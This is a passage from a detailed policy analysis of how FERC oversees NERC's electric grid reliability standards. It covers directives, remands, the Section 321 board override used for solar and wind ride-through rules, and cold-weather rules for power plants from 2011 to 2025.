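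### Answered or made stricter

NERC can address a FERC directive without making a standard stricter. In Order No. 693, FERC told NERC to consider various improvements that outside commenters had suggested, but said it required nothing beyond that consideration, so NERC could comply without changing any text.

Some responses to directives tighten one part of a rule and loosen another. In 2014, FERC approved a new definition of the equipment that most grid standards cover, which NERC had written in response to FERC's directives and the industry's concerns. The new definition barred companies from excluding certain high-voltage connections to power plants. It also widened an exclusion for local networks, which FERC said would reduce the burden on some companies. Counting the directives it "addressed" would not show whether the rules had become stricter overall.

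In a clearer example of tightening, FERC ordered NERC in 2010 to write a separate standard for certain relays, the devices that automatically disconnect a power plant to protect its equipment. Badly set relays can shut down plants unnecessarily during a disturbance and make it worse. The resulting standard was stricter and included mandatory requirements for the settings, but FERC did not propose to approve it until March 2014, four years after the order.

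Even in such cases, FERC may not deserve all the credit. NERC had planned to upgrade its standards before Order No. 693, so it would presumably have made some of the changes anyway. The physical-security standard is better evidence of FERC's influence, because NERC had no comparable standard before FERC's order and produced one within weeks. The order on access systems is also fairly strong evidence, since NERC had left them out of its proposed standard and added them after FERC objected.

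Each of these two directives named a missing duty, so anyone could check whether the new text included it. It is harder to tell whether NERC has fully complied with an order to make a risk assessment "adequate", because the drafting team still has to decide how much is enough. FERC can object again, as it did with the cold-weather rules for power plants, but each round takes more time.

FERC later decided that some of its directives weren't worth pursuing. In 2012 it invited NERC to identify unnecessary or redundant requirements, and in 2013 it approved the removal of 34 of them from 19 standards. It also withdrew 41 outstanding directives because it thought this would save effort without affecting the reliable operation of the grid. The total number of directives is therefore a poor measure of how much protection FERC added, though the withdrawals don't show that FERC had lowered its standards.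 NERC's 2016 figures for addressed and outstanding directives add up to all 819, so it presumably counted the 41 as addressed, even though FERC no longer required it to change anything for them.

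## Remands of weak standards

FERC can also refuse a standard. Section 215(d)(4) requires it to remand any proposal that it "disapproves in whole or in part". As with a directive, FERC may set a deadline for the new version but may not write it.

FERC has seldom remanded NERC's proposals. As of May 2025, First and Faugust counted seven remands: three standards, three interpretations and one definition. An interpretation is NERC's answer to a company that asks what a requirement means, and FERC reviews it under the same legal test as a standard. By comparison, FERC had issued 819 directives by March 2016.

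All three standards would have changed rules already in force. The interpretations concerned existing requirements, and FERC rejected the definition because it duplicated an existing one. So FERC has never issued a remand that would have left no rule in place.

### Planning to cut off customers

Transmission planners simulate equipment failures to see whether the rest of the grid can handle them. Under a standard called TPL-002, the network had to be able to supply all expected demand after the loss of any single element, such as a line or a transformer. If a simulation showed that it couldn't, the company had to plan a remedy, which might require expensive new equipment.

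As an exception, footnote b to the standard said that planned interruptions to "some local Network customers" might occur "in certain areas", without saying how many customers or which areas. The dispute was about customers whom a company would deliberately disconnect to keep equipment from overloading after a failure elsewhere. It did not concern customers served only by the failed equipment, who lose power whatever the planner does.

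In 2007, FERC said that planners should not rely on such disconnections after a single failure, and it ordered NERC to clarify the footnote. In June 2010, it relaxed its position slightly, saying it would accept a process for case-by-case exceptions at the "fringes" of the grid if companies could justify them technically.

NERC filed a new footnote in March 2011, four years after the original directive. A planner could still plan to disconnect customers if it documented the decision, evaluated alternatives and submitted the plan to "an open and transparent stakeholder process" that addressed comments. The footnote set no limit on how many customers could lose power. NERC said its drafting team had considered a limit but had no data to support any particular number. NERC and the regional bodies would audit whether the process had taken place and whether the planner had met the footnote's conditions,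 but they would not review the decision itself.

FERC rejected the footnote in April 2012 as vague, potentially unenforceable and unresponsive to its directives. *Transmission Planning Reliability Standards* (Order No. 762, 2012) gives the example of a planner that finds that losing one transformer would overload other equipment. The footnote would have let the planner disconnect any number of customers, at any location, instead of strengthening the network. Almost any public meeting would have satisfied the process requirement, and the planner could then have approved its own plan.

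As an example, California's State Water Project told FERC it had discovered that its transmission planner was relying on cutting power to the project's large pumps instead of upgrading the network. Nobody had consulted the project, although it was supposedly receiving the same firm service as other customers.

NERC's best argument was that disconnecting local customers is an economic decision about quality of service, which state and local authorities should make. A new line that spares a remote town a rare outage may well cost more than the outage. FERC had already accepted part of this argument by allowing exceptions at the fringes of the grid. But NERC had not surveyed how often planners used the old footnote, so the industry could not support its claim that such cases were rare. FERC ordered NERC to collect the data.

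Several companies warned FERC against a fixed limit, because planners allowed to disconnect 50 megawatts of demand might treat that as the normal solution. FERC agreed. It also rejected a limit based on a percentage of peak demand, since 1% of the peak in PJM, a large eastern grid region, would be about 1,600 megawatts, enough to supply some whole cities. It suggested combining a numerical limit with a review of each case, and giving NERC the final decision.

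The replacement, which FERC approved in Order No. 786 in October 2013, largely followed this suggestion. It set a ceiling of 75 megawatts for US companies and specified what the public process must include. For cuts of 25 megawatts or more, planners must also make sure the authorities responsible for retail service don't object, and NERC must check for harm to the wider grid.

The remand therefore produced the kind of limit that NERC's drafting team had said it could not justify. This is one of the clearest cases of FERC making a standard stricter without writing the standard itself. But more than six years passed between the first directive and the approval, and the old footnote stayed in force in the meantime.

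### A looser reserve rule for the West

Grid operators keep spare generating capacity, called contingency reserve, to replace a power plant or line that suddenly fails. Once they have used it, they need to restore it before something else fails. WECC, the western regional body, required them to do this within 60 minutes. It proposed to switch to the rule used in the rest of the continent, which allowed 90 minutes after an initial recovery period of 15 minutes.

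WECC's own data were evidence against the change. Six times in 15 years, a loss of more than 1,000 megawatts had been followed by a second one 60 to 90 minutes later. WECC considered this too infrequent to matter and said that the grid would normally become unstable only after a third large failure. FERC calculated that the West could face a potential major disturbance every two to three years, and found no documentation for WECC's claim about a third failure. It remanded the standard in October 2010 in Order No. 740, *Version One Regional Reliability Standard for Resource and Demand Balancing*.

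FERC also had a physical reason to treat the West differently. In most regions, heat limits how much power a line can carry, and a line can briefly exceed its normal rating because it takes time to heat up. Many western lines have a lower limit because too much power would make voltage or frequency unstable across the system. Exceeding that limit even briefly can start cascading outages, so operators have less time to respond. Three years earlier, WECC itself had told FERC that its stricter regional rules were critical to reliability.

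Supporters of the new standard pointed out that the old one rested on negotiations and engineering judgment from the 1960s, not on technical studies. FERC was therefore demanding better evidence for the change than it had for the old rule. This was defensible, because the old rule had worked for many years and the new one would have added a risk that was visible in WECC's data.

WECC also objected that FERC was creating a "one-way ratchet", in which regions could tighten their rules but never loosen them. WECC argued that companies would then propose weak rules from the start, and standards would settle at the "lowest common denominator". FERC replied that it would approve a looser rule if the region showed that it was adequate. This answers the legal objection better than the practical one, because a company that expects a strict rule to be hard to undo still has a reason to resist it.

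### One missing requirement

The third remand shows how little flexibility Section 215(d)(4) gives FERC. In 2019, NERC proposed to delete dozens of requirements that it considered redundant or unnecessary. Two of them, in a standard called FAC-008, made companies share information about how much power their equipment could safely carry. NERC argued that other standards already covered this.

FERC agreed about Requirement R7 but not about R8. Some transmission lines have more than one owner, and the weakest piece of equipment determines how much the whole line can carry. Without R8, an owner might not learn about a co-owner's weak component and could set the line's rating too high. FERC explained in Order No. 873, *Electric Reliability Organization Proposal to Retire Requirements in Reliability Standards* (2020), that it had to send back the entire revised standard, FAC-008-4, because it disapproved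 of removing R8.

To fix the standard, NERC only had to put R8 back. Its board adopted the new version on February 4, 2021, according to NERC's *Petition for RD21-4*. Electric Reliability Law Blog's *FERC Issues Order Approving Reliability Standard FAC-008-5* (2021) reports that FERC approved it on April 7, less than seven months after the remand, and that the new version dropped only R7. An agency with the power to edit standards could have restored R8 in the original order, but here the delay did no obvious harm because the old standard still protected the co-owners.

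### What binds the industry the next day

The main reason for the rarity of remands is that FERC can usually protect the public better by approving a flawed standard and ordering NERC to improve it. The choice depends on what rule already exists. (Companies normally get some time to prepare before an approved standard takes effect.)

| NERC's proposal | If FERC approves it and orders changes | If FERC remands it |
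|---|---|---|
| A weak standard where none exists | The weak standard applies | No standard applies |
| An improvement on the existing standard, but still too weak | The improved standard applies | The older, weaker standard applies |
| A loosening of the existing standard | The looser standard applies | The older, stricter standard applies |

A remand gives better immediate protection only in the last case. The western reserve rule and FAC-008-4 are both examples. Footnote b is a less clear example because the old text was also vague. Still, FERC thought the new text could let planners override the standard's main purpose.

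FERC also said that it can approve a standard and order improvements later only if the standard already meets the legal test for approval. Some commenters wanted it to do this with the new footnote b, but FERC could not say that the footnote met the test. In principle, FERC might therefore have to remand a very weak standard on a new danger, even though this would leave the public with no standard for that danger. The test is broad enough that FERC can usually approve a weak standard by finding that it is better than none.

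### A weak power or an effective threat

A small number of remands could mean that FERC tolerates weak standards, or that NERC avoids filing standards that FERC would reject. With each filing, NERC explains how the standard satisfies the criteria in Order No. 672, including the warning about the lowest common denominator. This shows that NERC anticipates FERC's review, but NERC could write such an explanation for a weak standard too.

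The number of directives is evidence against a strong version of the threat theory. If fear of a remand had kept flawed standards from being filed, FERC would not have needed to order so many changes. More than 330 of the 819 directives concerned standards that NERC had carried over from the voluntary era, so they are weak evidence about the threat's effect. Almost 490 others remain, though some of those called for new standards or procedures and did not correct a flaw in a filing.

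FERC normally announces that it intends to remand a standard and invites comments, which gives NERC a chance to change course. The final order came seven months after this warning in the western reserve case and six months after it in the footnote b case. WECC responded with more data and NERC with more arguments, but neither changed the text enough to avoid a remand. These two cases can't show how often warnings work, because a successful warning would not have ended in a remand.

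Better evidence would come from the proposed remands that FERC never carried out. Moot describes one from March 2010, when FERC proposed to reject a standard for correcting the small errors that build up in electric clocks as the grid's frequency drifts. That proposal does not appear in First and Faugust's list of remands. The threat worked if NERC withdrew or strengthened such standards, but not if FERC relented without getting a change. Successive drafts of standards would also help, especially if a drafting team tightened its text after FERC's staff objected and said it did so to avoid rejection.

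The threat of a remand should also work better against attempts to weaken existing standards than against weak standards for new dangers. Companies that want to loosen a rule lose something if FERC remands the proposal, because the strict rule remains. Companies facing a new duty they dislike may welcome a remand because it postpones the duty, so for new dangers FERC needs a directive with a deadline.

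Repeated remands could also end in a standoff, as Moot pointed out, with NERC submitting versions that FERC keeps rejecting. In *A Modest Proposal for Reforms of the FERC's Reliability and Enforcement Programs* (2012), he suggested that FERC's technical staff comment in writing on the most important drafts before NERC files them. At the time, the staff mostly gave drafting teams informal oral advice. Written comments would make it easier to see whether a team had responded to a warning, and might save years of work on a standard that FERC would not accept.

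### How much weight the experts deserve

FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical judgment, and every remand overrides that judgment. In 2010, Moot argued that FERC was overriding it too readily. FERC had proposed to reject the clock-error standard and to replace NERC's interpretation of a planning requirement with its own. In both cases, it did not discuss the weight due to NERC's expertise.

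Moot wanted FERC to treat NERC roughly as courts treat federal agencies. A court normally upholds an agency's rule if the agency has considered the important issues and given a rational explanation that fits the evidence, even if the judges would have chosen differently. FERC would likewise approve a standard and order no changes if NERC gave a rational explanation for it. Moot argued that NERC and the industry have more expertise than FERC, that Congress gave them the job of drafting standards, and that their process offers more chances to participate. He acknowledged that FERC, unlike a court, has its own experts and can order changes.

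Moot also conceded that NERC explained itself badly. It typically sent FERC a collection of drafts, comments and replies, sometimes 500 pages or more, with no technical report supporting the standard. FERC said it could not give weight to reasoning that NERC had not supplied. Moot thought NERC should provide a short account of the issues and alternatives. That would have met part of FERC's complaint with little extra work.

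The argument then moved to omissions, after FERC ordered NERC to deal with a problem that its standard on protective relays did not cover. Two trade associations objected that leaving something out is also a technical judgment and deserves due weight. FERC replied in 2011 that it owed no weight to an unexplained omission, but that it must give due weight to one if NERC explains the technical basis for it. This rule matters for weak standards because it makes the drafting body defend omissions, which are easy to overlook.

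Moot considered FERC's principles generally sound by 2012 but still asked whether it deferred "more in word than in deed". One dispute suggests that FERC did sometimes defer in practice. NERC had proposed a formula for the minimum distance between trees and power lines. FERC's staff commissioned a study from a Department of Energy laboratory, which strongly criticized using the formula for trees. After NERC supplied more information, FERC proposed in October 2012 to accept the formula as one reasonable method.

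The western reserve case is a good test of Moot's proposal. WECC had defended the longer period on the grounds that it matched the rule elsewhere and that a second large failure in the extra time was rare. A deferential reviewer might have called that rational and approved the looser rule, while a stricter one could have said that it ignored the West's unstable lines and contradicted what WECC had said three years earlier. The industry also disagreed about how much deference the experts deserved. Xcel complained that FERC had shown them none, while Puget Sound, another utility, said that FERC owed no deference to a proposal whose method for sizing the reserve was based on eight hours of data.

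Engineers can estimate how often a second failure will occur, but their expertise doesn't determine how much of that risk the public should accept to save money. Moot recognized that many reliability decisions involve such trade-offs, and thought an open process with broad voting was a good way to make them. His view would be more convincing if customers, who bear much of the risk, had more than a tiny share of the vote. FERC therefore has good reason to give considerable weight to NERC's engineers on how the grid behaves, and less on how much safety is enough.

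## Overriding the industry vote

When FERC orders a stronger standard, NERC has to submit one, but until 2011 NERC's rules let the ballot body block it. A draft that obeyed FERC's directive still needed two-thirds of the weighted vote before NERC's board could consider it, so voters holding slightly more than a third could keep it from reaching FERC. FERC described this conflict in its *Order Directing NERC to Propose Modification of Electric Reliability Organization Rules* on March 18, 2010, and gave NERC 90 days to propose a remedy.

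### A requirement that disappeared

FERC's example came from FAC-008, the equipment-rating standard that was later the subject of a remand. In Order No. 693, FERC had told NERC to make owners identify the weakest component of each facility and, for critical facilities, calculate how much more power the facility could carry without that limit. Some companies objected that this information would mainly help power traders. FERC replied that grid operators need it to judge how to run the system reliably, and that the rule would not require anyone to buy new equipment. Nobody asked FERC to reconsider, so the directive became final.

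A drafting team wrote the requirement into a new version, which won 70.01% approval in November 2008. At that time, a single no vote with reasons forced a second ballot. Several voters repeated the objection about trading, and the team answered that it had to follow a final directive whatever the industry thought of its benefits. Approval fell to 57.37% in the second ballot. Votes carried over from the first ballot unless members changed them, so approval could fall only if members cast new votes.

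The defeat ended the project. In January 2009, NERC's Standards Committee started over with a draft that omitted the disputed requirement, and told the new team only to "consider" FERC's directives. NERC's board approved that version in May 2010, two months after FERC objected to the whole episode.

When FERC certified NERC in 2006, it worried that the two-thirds rule would let a small part of the industry veto improvements. It later kept the rule, but reserved the right to revisit it if voters defeated a standard in order to pass a less stringent one, a description that closely fits the FAC-008 ballots.

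FERC also worried about the reverse case, which it called "balloting up". Volunteers who disagreed with a directive could write a draft that ignored it, and the ballot body could pass that draft. NERC's board would then have to choose between filing a standard that didn't comply and filing nothing.

### How to respond, but not whether

NERC, two Georgia transmission companies and several trade associations asked FERC to reverse the March order, fearing that FERC would use the new rules to dictate standards. FERC refused in September, in its *Order Denying Rehearing, Denying Clarification, Denying Reconsideration, and Denying Request* (2010). It ruled that NERC had to respond to a directive but could choose how, and that voting down the resulting standard was not another way to appeal the directive.

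The Georgia companies had quoted Order No. 693 as if FERC asked only that its own comments "receive consideration". FERC pointed out that the companies had inserted "the Commission's" in brackets. The original sentence referred only to suggestions from outside commenters.

NERC also argued that Section 215's requirements for openness and a balance of interests called for a consensus process of the kind accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that sets rules for organizations that write standards. FERC answered that such a process was one acceptable way to meet the law, and that ANSI did not require a two-thirds vote. The text of Section 215 supports FERC's reading, because it lists notice, public comment, due process, openness and balance, but doesn't mention consensus or a ballot.

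NERC's best practical argument was that FERC was changing the system because of one case. NERC had addressed about 175 of roughly 550 directives on the substance of standards, and could point out that the industry had not broadly resisted them. FERC said it did not have to wait for more failures. It could have added that counting defeated drafts understates the effect of a veto, since a drafting team that expects to lose may weaken its draft before the vote.

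The Canadian Electricity Association worried instead that the two countries would end up with different rules. Canadian authorities had accepted NERC's standards partly because no single government could rewrite them. FERC replied that it was not asking for the power to rewrite standards, but the remedy NERC eventually proposed still left a small possibility that the two countries' rules would differ.

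### What the board can do under Section 321

NERC filed its proposal in December 2010, and FERC approved it the following March in its *Order on Compliance Filing* (2011). The new rule, Section 321, applies when the ordinary process has not produced a standard that addresses a regulator's directive. It gives NERC's board these options.

1. *Return the draft.* If the ballot body has passed a draft that does not address the directive, the board can send it back to the Standards Committee with instructions.
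2. *Hold a conference and vote again.* If the ballot body has rejected a draft that does address the directive, the board can order a technical conference, after which the committee may revise the draft. A new ballot must follow within 45 days. With two-thirds of the weighted vote, the draft passes in the usual way. With at least 60%, the board may adopt it after considering public comments.
3. *Order a draft.* The board can tell the Standards Committee to prepare a standard that complies and, if the committee fails, tell NERC's managers to write it. The public has 45 days to comment, but the industry does not vote. The board may change the text before adopting it.
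4. *File a draft that it does not support.* To adopt a standard under the second or third option, the board must find it fair and in the public interest, considering whether it is practical, technically sound and worth its cost. If the board cannot do so, it can still send the draft to FERC and recommend against it.

The 60% threshold is a modest change, since opponents need more than 40% of the weighted vote to block a draft instead of slightly more than a third. The FAC-008 draft that led to the rule received 57.37%, so it would still have failed. The third option matters much more because it takes the decision away from the voters.

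The National Rural Electric Cooperative Association objected to the fourth option. Section 215 requires NERC to file each standard "that it proposes to be made effective", and the association argued that NERC could not file one it opposed. FERC replied that those words cover NERC's own proposals, and that the paragraph on directives has no such condition. FERC could therefore approve a draft that both the industry and NERC's board had rejected. But NERC's rules had no procedure for sending such a draft to the Canadian authorities, so a standard approved this way might apply only in the United States.

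Section 321 allows the board to use its powers but does not require it to. FERC noted this and added that NERC had to answer directives, so it had to use whatever powers it had. FERC still could not write a standard under the new rule. NERC's independent board gained the power to overrule the voters, while the power to draft without them went first to a committee elected by the industry and then to NERC's staff.

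In 2023, FERC approved further changes to NERC's rules. They ended NERC's duty to keep its ANSI accreditation, which had been one of the main arguments for the old voting process. They also added Section 322, which lets the board direct work on a standard for an urgent danger without the directive from FERC or another authority that Section 321 requires.

### First use: keeping solar and wind plants connected

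The board went more than 13 years without using Section 321, until PRC-029-1. This Order No. 901 standard requires solar plants, wind farms and batteries to stay connected ("ride through") during voltage and frequency disturbances of a specified size and length. FERC's deadline for it was November 4, 2024.

The ballot body rejected three drafts between April and August 2024. The third received 52.89% (Bennett, Brumfield and Calderon, *Standards Committee and NERC Generator Ride-through (PRC-029-1)*, 2024). That was too low even for the 60% rule. On August 15, three days after the ballot closed, the board chose the second option, a conference and another vote (NERC, *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time*, 2024).

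Much of the dispute was about frequency. North American grids run at 60 cycles per second, and the standard lists how far the frequency must stray, and for how long, before a plant may disconnect. Wider limits are stricter because a plant must stay connected through larger swings. The third draft set wider limits than IEEE 2800-2022, a voluntary engineering standard that manufacturers commonly design to.

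NERC's *Summary of Issues and Alternatives Considered, Proposed Reliability Standard PRC-029-1* (2024) records the arguments made at the conference on September 4 and 5. Manufacturers said that many plants designed before 2014 could not meet the draft's limits without new hardware, and one panelist put the affected capacity at about 20 gigawatts. Some panelists noted that the recent disturbances NERC had presented all involved voltage, so the need for stricter frequency limits was unclear.

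NERC polled the attendees. For existing plants, 64% wanted to keep the older standard's limits, 29% preferred the IEEE limits and 6% supported the draft. For future plants, 90% wanted the IEEE limits. NERC's staff then settled the main changes with representatives of the Standards Committee and some of the drafting team. FERC's staff took part in these discussions, so FERC had some influence on the text before NERC filed it.

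The fourth draft received 77.88% approval, NERC later told FERC in *Reply Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*. This exceeded the ordinary two-thirds threshold, so the board didn't need to use its power to adopt a draft with only 60% approval. The board adopted the standard on October 8, and NERC filed it on the day of FERC's deadline.

### Was the passed text weaker?

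On frequency, it clearly was.

| Matter | Draft rejected in August 2024 | Text that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency limits | Wider than IEEE 2800-2022 | The same as IEEE 2800-2022 |
| Exemptions for existing plants whose hardware cannot comply | From voltage requirements only | From voltage and frequency requirements |
| Meaning of "ride-through" | The "entire" plant keeps operating "in its entirety" | The plant "remains connected and continues to operate" |
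| Proof of a hardware limit | No exception for trade secrets | Owners may withhold manufacturers' trade secrets from everyone except the enforcement authority |
| Speed of frequency change that a plant must withstand | 5 hertz per second | 5 hertz per second, with exemptions for existing hardware |

NERC rejected some of what the voters wanted. It refused to keep the old limits for existing plants because most of their inverters could already do better, and it did not want to lower "the bar of performance". It also rejected the definition of ride-through that 68% of those polled had preferred, which required only an "ability to withstand" disturbances within "defined limits". NERC thought those phrases were too unclear, and adopted a definition based on one that 16% had preferred.

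The final text was also stricter than the rule it replaced, which covered the settings of a plant's protective equipment. The new standard covers what the plant does during a disturbance, so a solar farm with correct settings could still violate it if another part of its control system cut off its output.

The case for exempting old plants was fairly strong. NERC feared that owners would retire plants or take them offline to refit them when it was already predicting power shortages in many areas. Much of the evidence came from manufacturers and owners with money at stake, but NERC's own survey data supported it, suggesting that about twice as many plants would fail the third draft's limits as the final ones. The exemptions are also narrow on paper. An owner must identify the equipment that cannot comply, document the limitation and state what the plant can still do, and the exemption ends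 when the owner replaces the equipment.

The case for relaxing the frequency limits for plants not yet built was weaker, because an exemption for old hardware would have solved that problem without lowering the requirement for future plants. NERC answered that manufacturers were already designing to the IEEE limits and that nobody had studied how much the wider, stricter limits would help. That is a reason to doubt the stricter limits, but commissioning the study was NERC's responsibility. By then a ballot had failed and the deadline was weeks away, so NERC had little chance to find out whether the extra protection was worth the cost.

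We can therefore learn less about overriding the industry from this episode than the name of the power suggests. The board forced a decision and kept to FERC's schedule, but it did so by changing the draft until enough voters accepted it. The threat of a board-ordered draft may have persuaded some of them, but the concessions matched the main complaints so closely that they probably account for much of the rise from 52.89% to 77.88%. Mann reported in RTO Insider that the board used Section 321 again in January 2025, for a cold-weather standard.

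### FERC accepts the compromise

Order No. 901 had allowed NERC to consider exempting existing plants only from the voltage requirements. NERC had extended the exemption to the frequency requirements, and several companies wanted it to be broader still. The wind developer Ørsted and the utility Dominion complained that it left out projects not yet running but whose owners had already contracted for equipment. Ørsted warned that developers might abandon such projects and asked FERC to remand the standard.

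Louisiana's utility regulator made the opposite complaint, calling the exemption a compromise that favored the owners of older plants. It said the exemption threatened reliability because grid operators would have to cope with an unknown number of plants disconnecting unexpectedly. Five large grid operators supported the standard but said they would not accept broader exemptions.

FERC approved the standard in July 2025 in Order No. 909, *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025). It found the exemption process reasonable, including the part on frequency, which it had not originally authorized. It did not insist on the stricter limits, although NERC had openly told FERC that it dropped them because of industry comments at the conference. A remand would have kept the older, weaker rule in force. But FERC could have ordered NERC to study wider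 limits for new plants while still approving the standard, and it chose not to.

The order did direct NERC to clarify within 12 months what evidence an owner needs for an exemption. NERC also had to decide whether to make allowances for projects with long construction times and for certain plants connected by high-voltage direct-current lines, which are often used for distant offshore wind farms. In making these allowances, NERC could go beyond the limits of Order No. 901. FERC also asked for a report on how the exemptions affect reliability, due 18 months after the deadline for owners to request them.

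The permitted exceptions grew at each stage. FERC first allowed exceptions for voltage, NERC added frequency to win the vote, and FERC then invited NERC to consider exempting two more groups of plants. There was an engineering argument for each step, and FERC warned that future projects must meet the requirements in full. The report on exemptions should show how much protection the grid lost, but even after it comes out, exempt plants may keep their exemptions until their owners replace the equipment.

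NERC scheduled a conference on these remaining issues for November 5, 2025 (Stradford, 2025, *Industry Input Sought on Exemption Volume and Impact of New Standard*). The revised standard later passed its industry ballot easily.

### Speed and the reform of the whole process

Two clean-energy trade associations told FERC that NERC had added or rewritten major parts of the ride-through standard in September 2024, including the discussion of evidence for exemptions, and had left no opportunity to revise the standard further in response to comments. NERC replied that it had followed its approved rules and held several rounds of comments and ballots. Both were right, and the rules allowed 45 days for the conference, the revision and the vote. The next year, FERC sent back several matters for clarification, including the evidence for exemptions.

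The Western Interconnection Regional Advisory Body, which represents western states and provinces on grid reliability, shared some of this concern. In its comments on the ride-through standard, it said the process had not allowed full participation, which would have been especially useful for urgent projects like those under Order No. 901. It recommended that NERC review the process so that it could take in industry feedback more efficiently. A fast process can leave mistakes that take another year to fix. Western grid operators have particular reason to care about this because their network's physical limits differ from those elsewhere.

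The reforms that NERC's board accepted in February 2026 are meant to speed up all standards, not only those that FERC orders. Simpler ballots and a faster track could reduce the need for Section 321, because fewer drafts would get stuck. But they would not necessarily make the drafts stricter, because drafting teams would have the same reasons to compromise if the same companies vote, and less time to gather evidence against a weak proposal.

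The plan to retire the Standards Committee means that NERC will have to reassign the committee's jobs under Section 321. The committee receives the drafts that the board returns, organizes the conference and has the first chance to write a board-ordered standard. Giving those jobs to NERC's staff or to an independent panel of experts would make the board's power to act without the industry more credible, while giving them to another body elected by the industry would change little.

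The full package had not reached FERC by December 2026, and the ballot body could still reject the changes to the voting rules. If it does, FERC can propose its own changes under Section 215(f), the authority it used for its March 2010 order.

### Data centers as a live test

The standards for data centers and other large computing sites, which NERC filed in November 2026, were awaiting FERC's decision in early December.

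A two-thirds vote within three months of a directive is a good result for NERC, and it meant the board did not have to overrule anyone. The voters may have been more willing to approve the standards because they knew the board could act without their approval. But NERC had also made the standards easier to accept by raising the size threshold and postponing the duty to ride through voltage disturbances. The solar and wind standard, which required something similar, took four ballots and several concessions to pass. Owners of existing data centers will probably ask NERC to exempt equipment already installed, as the owners of solar and wind plants did.

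FERC can approve the initial standards and, in the same order, set a date for the ride-through requirement. The board could then enforce that directive under Section 321 if the ballot body resisted. Without a specific directive on ride-through, the board would have to use its newer and broader power under Section 322 or accept whatever two-thirds of the voters will support.

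## Cold-weather rules for power plants, 2011 to 2025

In January 2025, NERC's board used Section 321 for the second time, to finish a standard that makes power plants prepare for extreme cold. Cold weather is the hardest case for this system of oversight because FERC and NERC had known of the danger for almost 14 years, and for nearly all of that time FERC could have ordered a standard and NERC's board could have overridden the industry's vote on it.

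### A warning and a guideline

An arctic cold front hit Texas and the Southwest in early February 2011 and knocked out 29,700 megawatts of generation. Grid operators cut off customers in rotation to keep the system stable. According to NERC's *February 2011 Southwest Cold Weather Event*, about 1.3 million customers had no power at the worst point, and 4.4 million lost it at some point over three days. In their joint *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011), published that August, FERC and NERC staff traced most of the outages to the weather. FERC later said that the industry had known since at least 2011 that it must prepare its plants for cold.

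In September 2012, NERC's Standards Committee accepted a request for a winterization standard and authorized a team to refine it. All five members came from power companies. By early April 2013, they had a revised request ready for public comment. It aimed to close a gap in an existing standard on emergency planning.

Then two other NERC committees, one on grid operations and one on reliability risks, advised against going ahead. According to NERC's *Project 2013-01 Cold Weather Preparedness SAR Recommendation and Lessons Learned* (2013), the team understood that these committees blamed the 2011 outages on companies "not sharing institutional knowledge and business practices." The operating committee had just approved a voluntary guideline on winter readiness, and both committees thought the guideline should be the remedy. The team also recognized that prevailing industry opinion was against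 a standard. It recommended rejecting the request, and the project ended.

The committees had a point, since companies in Texas could learn a lot from companies in cold regions about keeping plants running. But lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. A guideline doesn't change the fact that insulation and heaters cost money, and that an owner may wait years for a freeze severe enough to justify them.

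The project ended before anyone had drafted a standard, so the ballot body never voted on one. Section 321 did not apply, because FERC had not ordered a standard. At the time, FERC was willing to act first on other dangers, such as geomagnetic storms and physical attacks.

### Eight winters later

Cold weather caused 19,500 megawatts of outages in January 2014 and 15,800 in January 2018. In 2018, operators needed only voluntary cuts in demand, which may have made the danger look manageable. FERC's and NERC's staffs repeated the warning in a 2019 report on the 2018 event. A later survey found that, after years of voluntary guidance, a third of the plant owners and operators surveyed still had no winterization provisions.

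NERC had meanwhile started a new standards project, but it moved slowly. *Cold Weather SDT Planning February Posting* (Mann, 2020) reported that in January 2020, two years after the 2018 event, the team was still revising its request in response to industry comments.

The next severe storm came in February 2021. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) reports that 1,045 generating units in Texas and the south-central states went offline, failed to start or lost output. The main Texas grid was missing an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation for more than two days, equal to nearly half the highest winter demand it had ever served. To prevent a collapse, operators across the region cut off a combined 23,418 megawatts of demand, the largest such cutoff in US history. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. At least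 210 people died, mostly from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning.

A winterization standard would not have prevented all of this, because cold also cut the supply of natural gas that many plants burn, and NERC's standards don't cover gas wells. But frozen plants were a large part of the problem, and the part NERC could have regulated.

FERC's chairman, Rich Glick, said in September 2021 that the recommendations from 2011 "were not acted on." That is accurate about binding rules but a little too harsh on NERC, which had written the guideline. Even after the storm, the Standards Committee voted to delay NERC's next cold-weather project despite a plea from a NERC vice president, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Standards Committee Delays Action on Cold Weather SAR*.

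### Four versions of the rule

NERC filed the first binding rules in June 2021, in response to the 2018 event. They required owners to write a cold-weather plan for each plant, train staff and share data about the plant's limits. An owner whose plant would freeze at 15°F could comply by recording that fact and telling the grid operator. This let operators stop counting on plants likely to fail, but it didn't keep any plant running.

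NERC's next standard, EOP-012-1, introduced a duty to operate in the cold. Owners had to calculate an "Extreme Cold Weather Temperature" for each plant, defined as the level that only 0.2% of the site's hourly temperatures in December, January and February since 2000 fall below. On average, about four of the roughly 2,160 hours in each winter are colder than this threshold. Those hours tend to cluster in the worst storms, so a plant could meet the standard and still freeze in the kind of storm that prompted it. FERC acknowledged that future temperatures could fall below the threshold but accepted it as a reasonable start, since the earlier rules had set no minimum temperature.

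NERC revised EOP-012 twice after that. The main differences between the four texts are as follows.

| | 2021 standards | EOP-012-1 (2023) | EOP-012-2 (2024) | EOP-012-3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants covered | All generating units in the bulk system | Units with a commitment or duty to run for four hours or more at or below freezing, and units that restart the grid after a blackout | All units in the bulk system, but those with no commitment or duty to run at or below freezing need no freeze protection | Little change |
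| Who may declare an exemption | No duty to run in the cold, so no exemption needed | The owner, for constraints that it defines | The owner, under loose criteria that include cost | The owner, on grounds in a list |
| Who checks it | Not applicable | Nobody named | Nobody in advance; NERC and regional bodies may look during audits | The enforcement body, usually regional, must approve it |
| Repairs due | No repair duty | On the owner's own timetable, with no maximum | Within 24 months for existing equipment or 48 for new equipment; the owner may extend | Before the next December for a plant that froze; up to 36 months after the event for similar plants; otherwise 24 or 48 months; extensions need approval |
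| What FERC ordered changed | FERC and NERC staff recommended stronger standards in November 2021 | Coverage, exemptions, checks, repair deadlines, the length of time existing plants must run, and the start date | Cost wording, checks, repair deadlines, extensions, and how often owners review exemptions | Nothing in the requirements; FERC moved up the start date and ordered reports |

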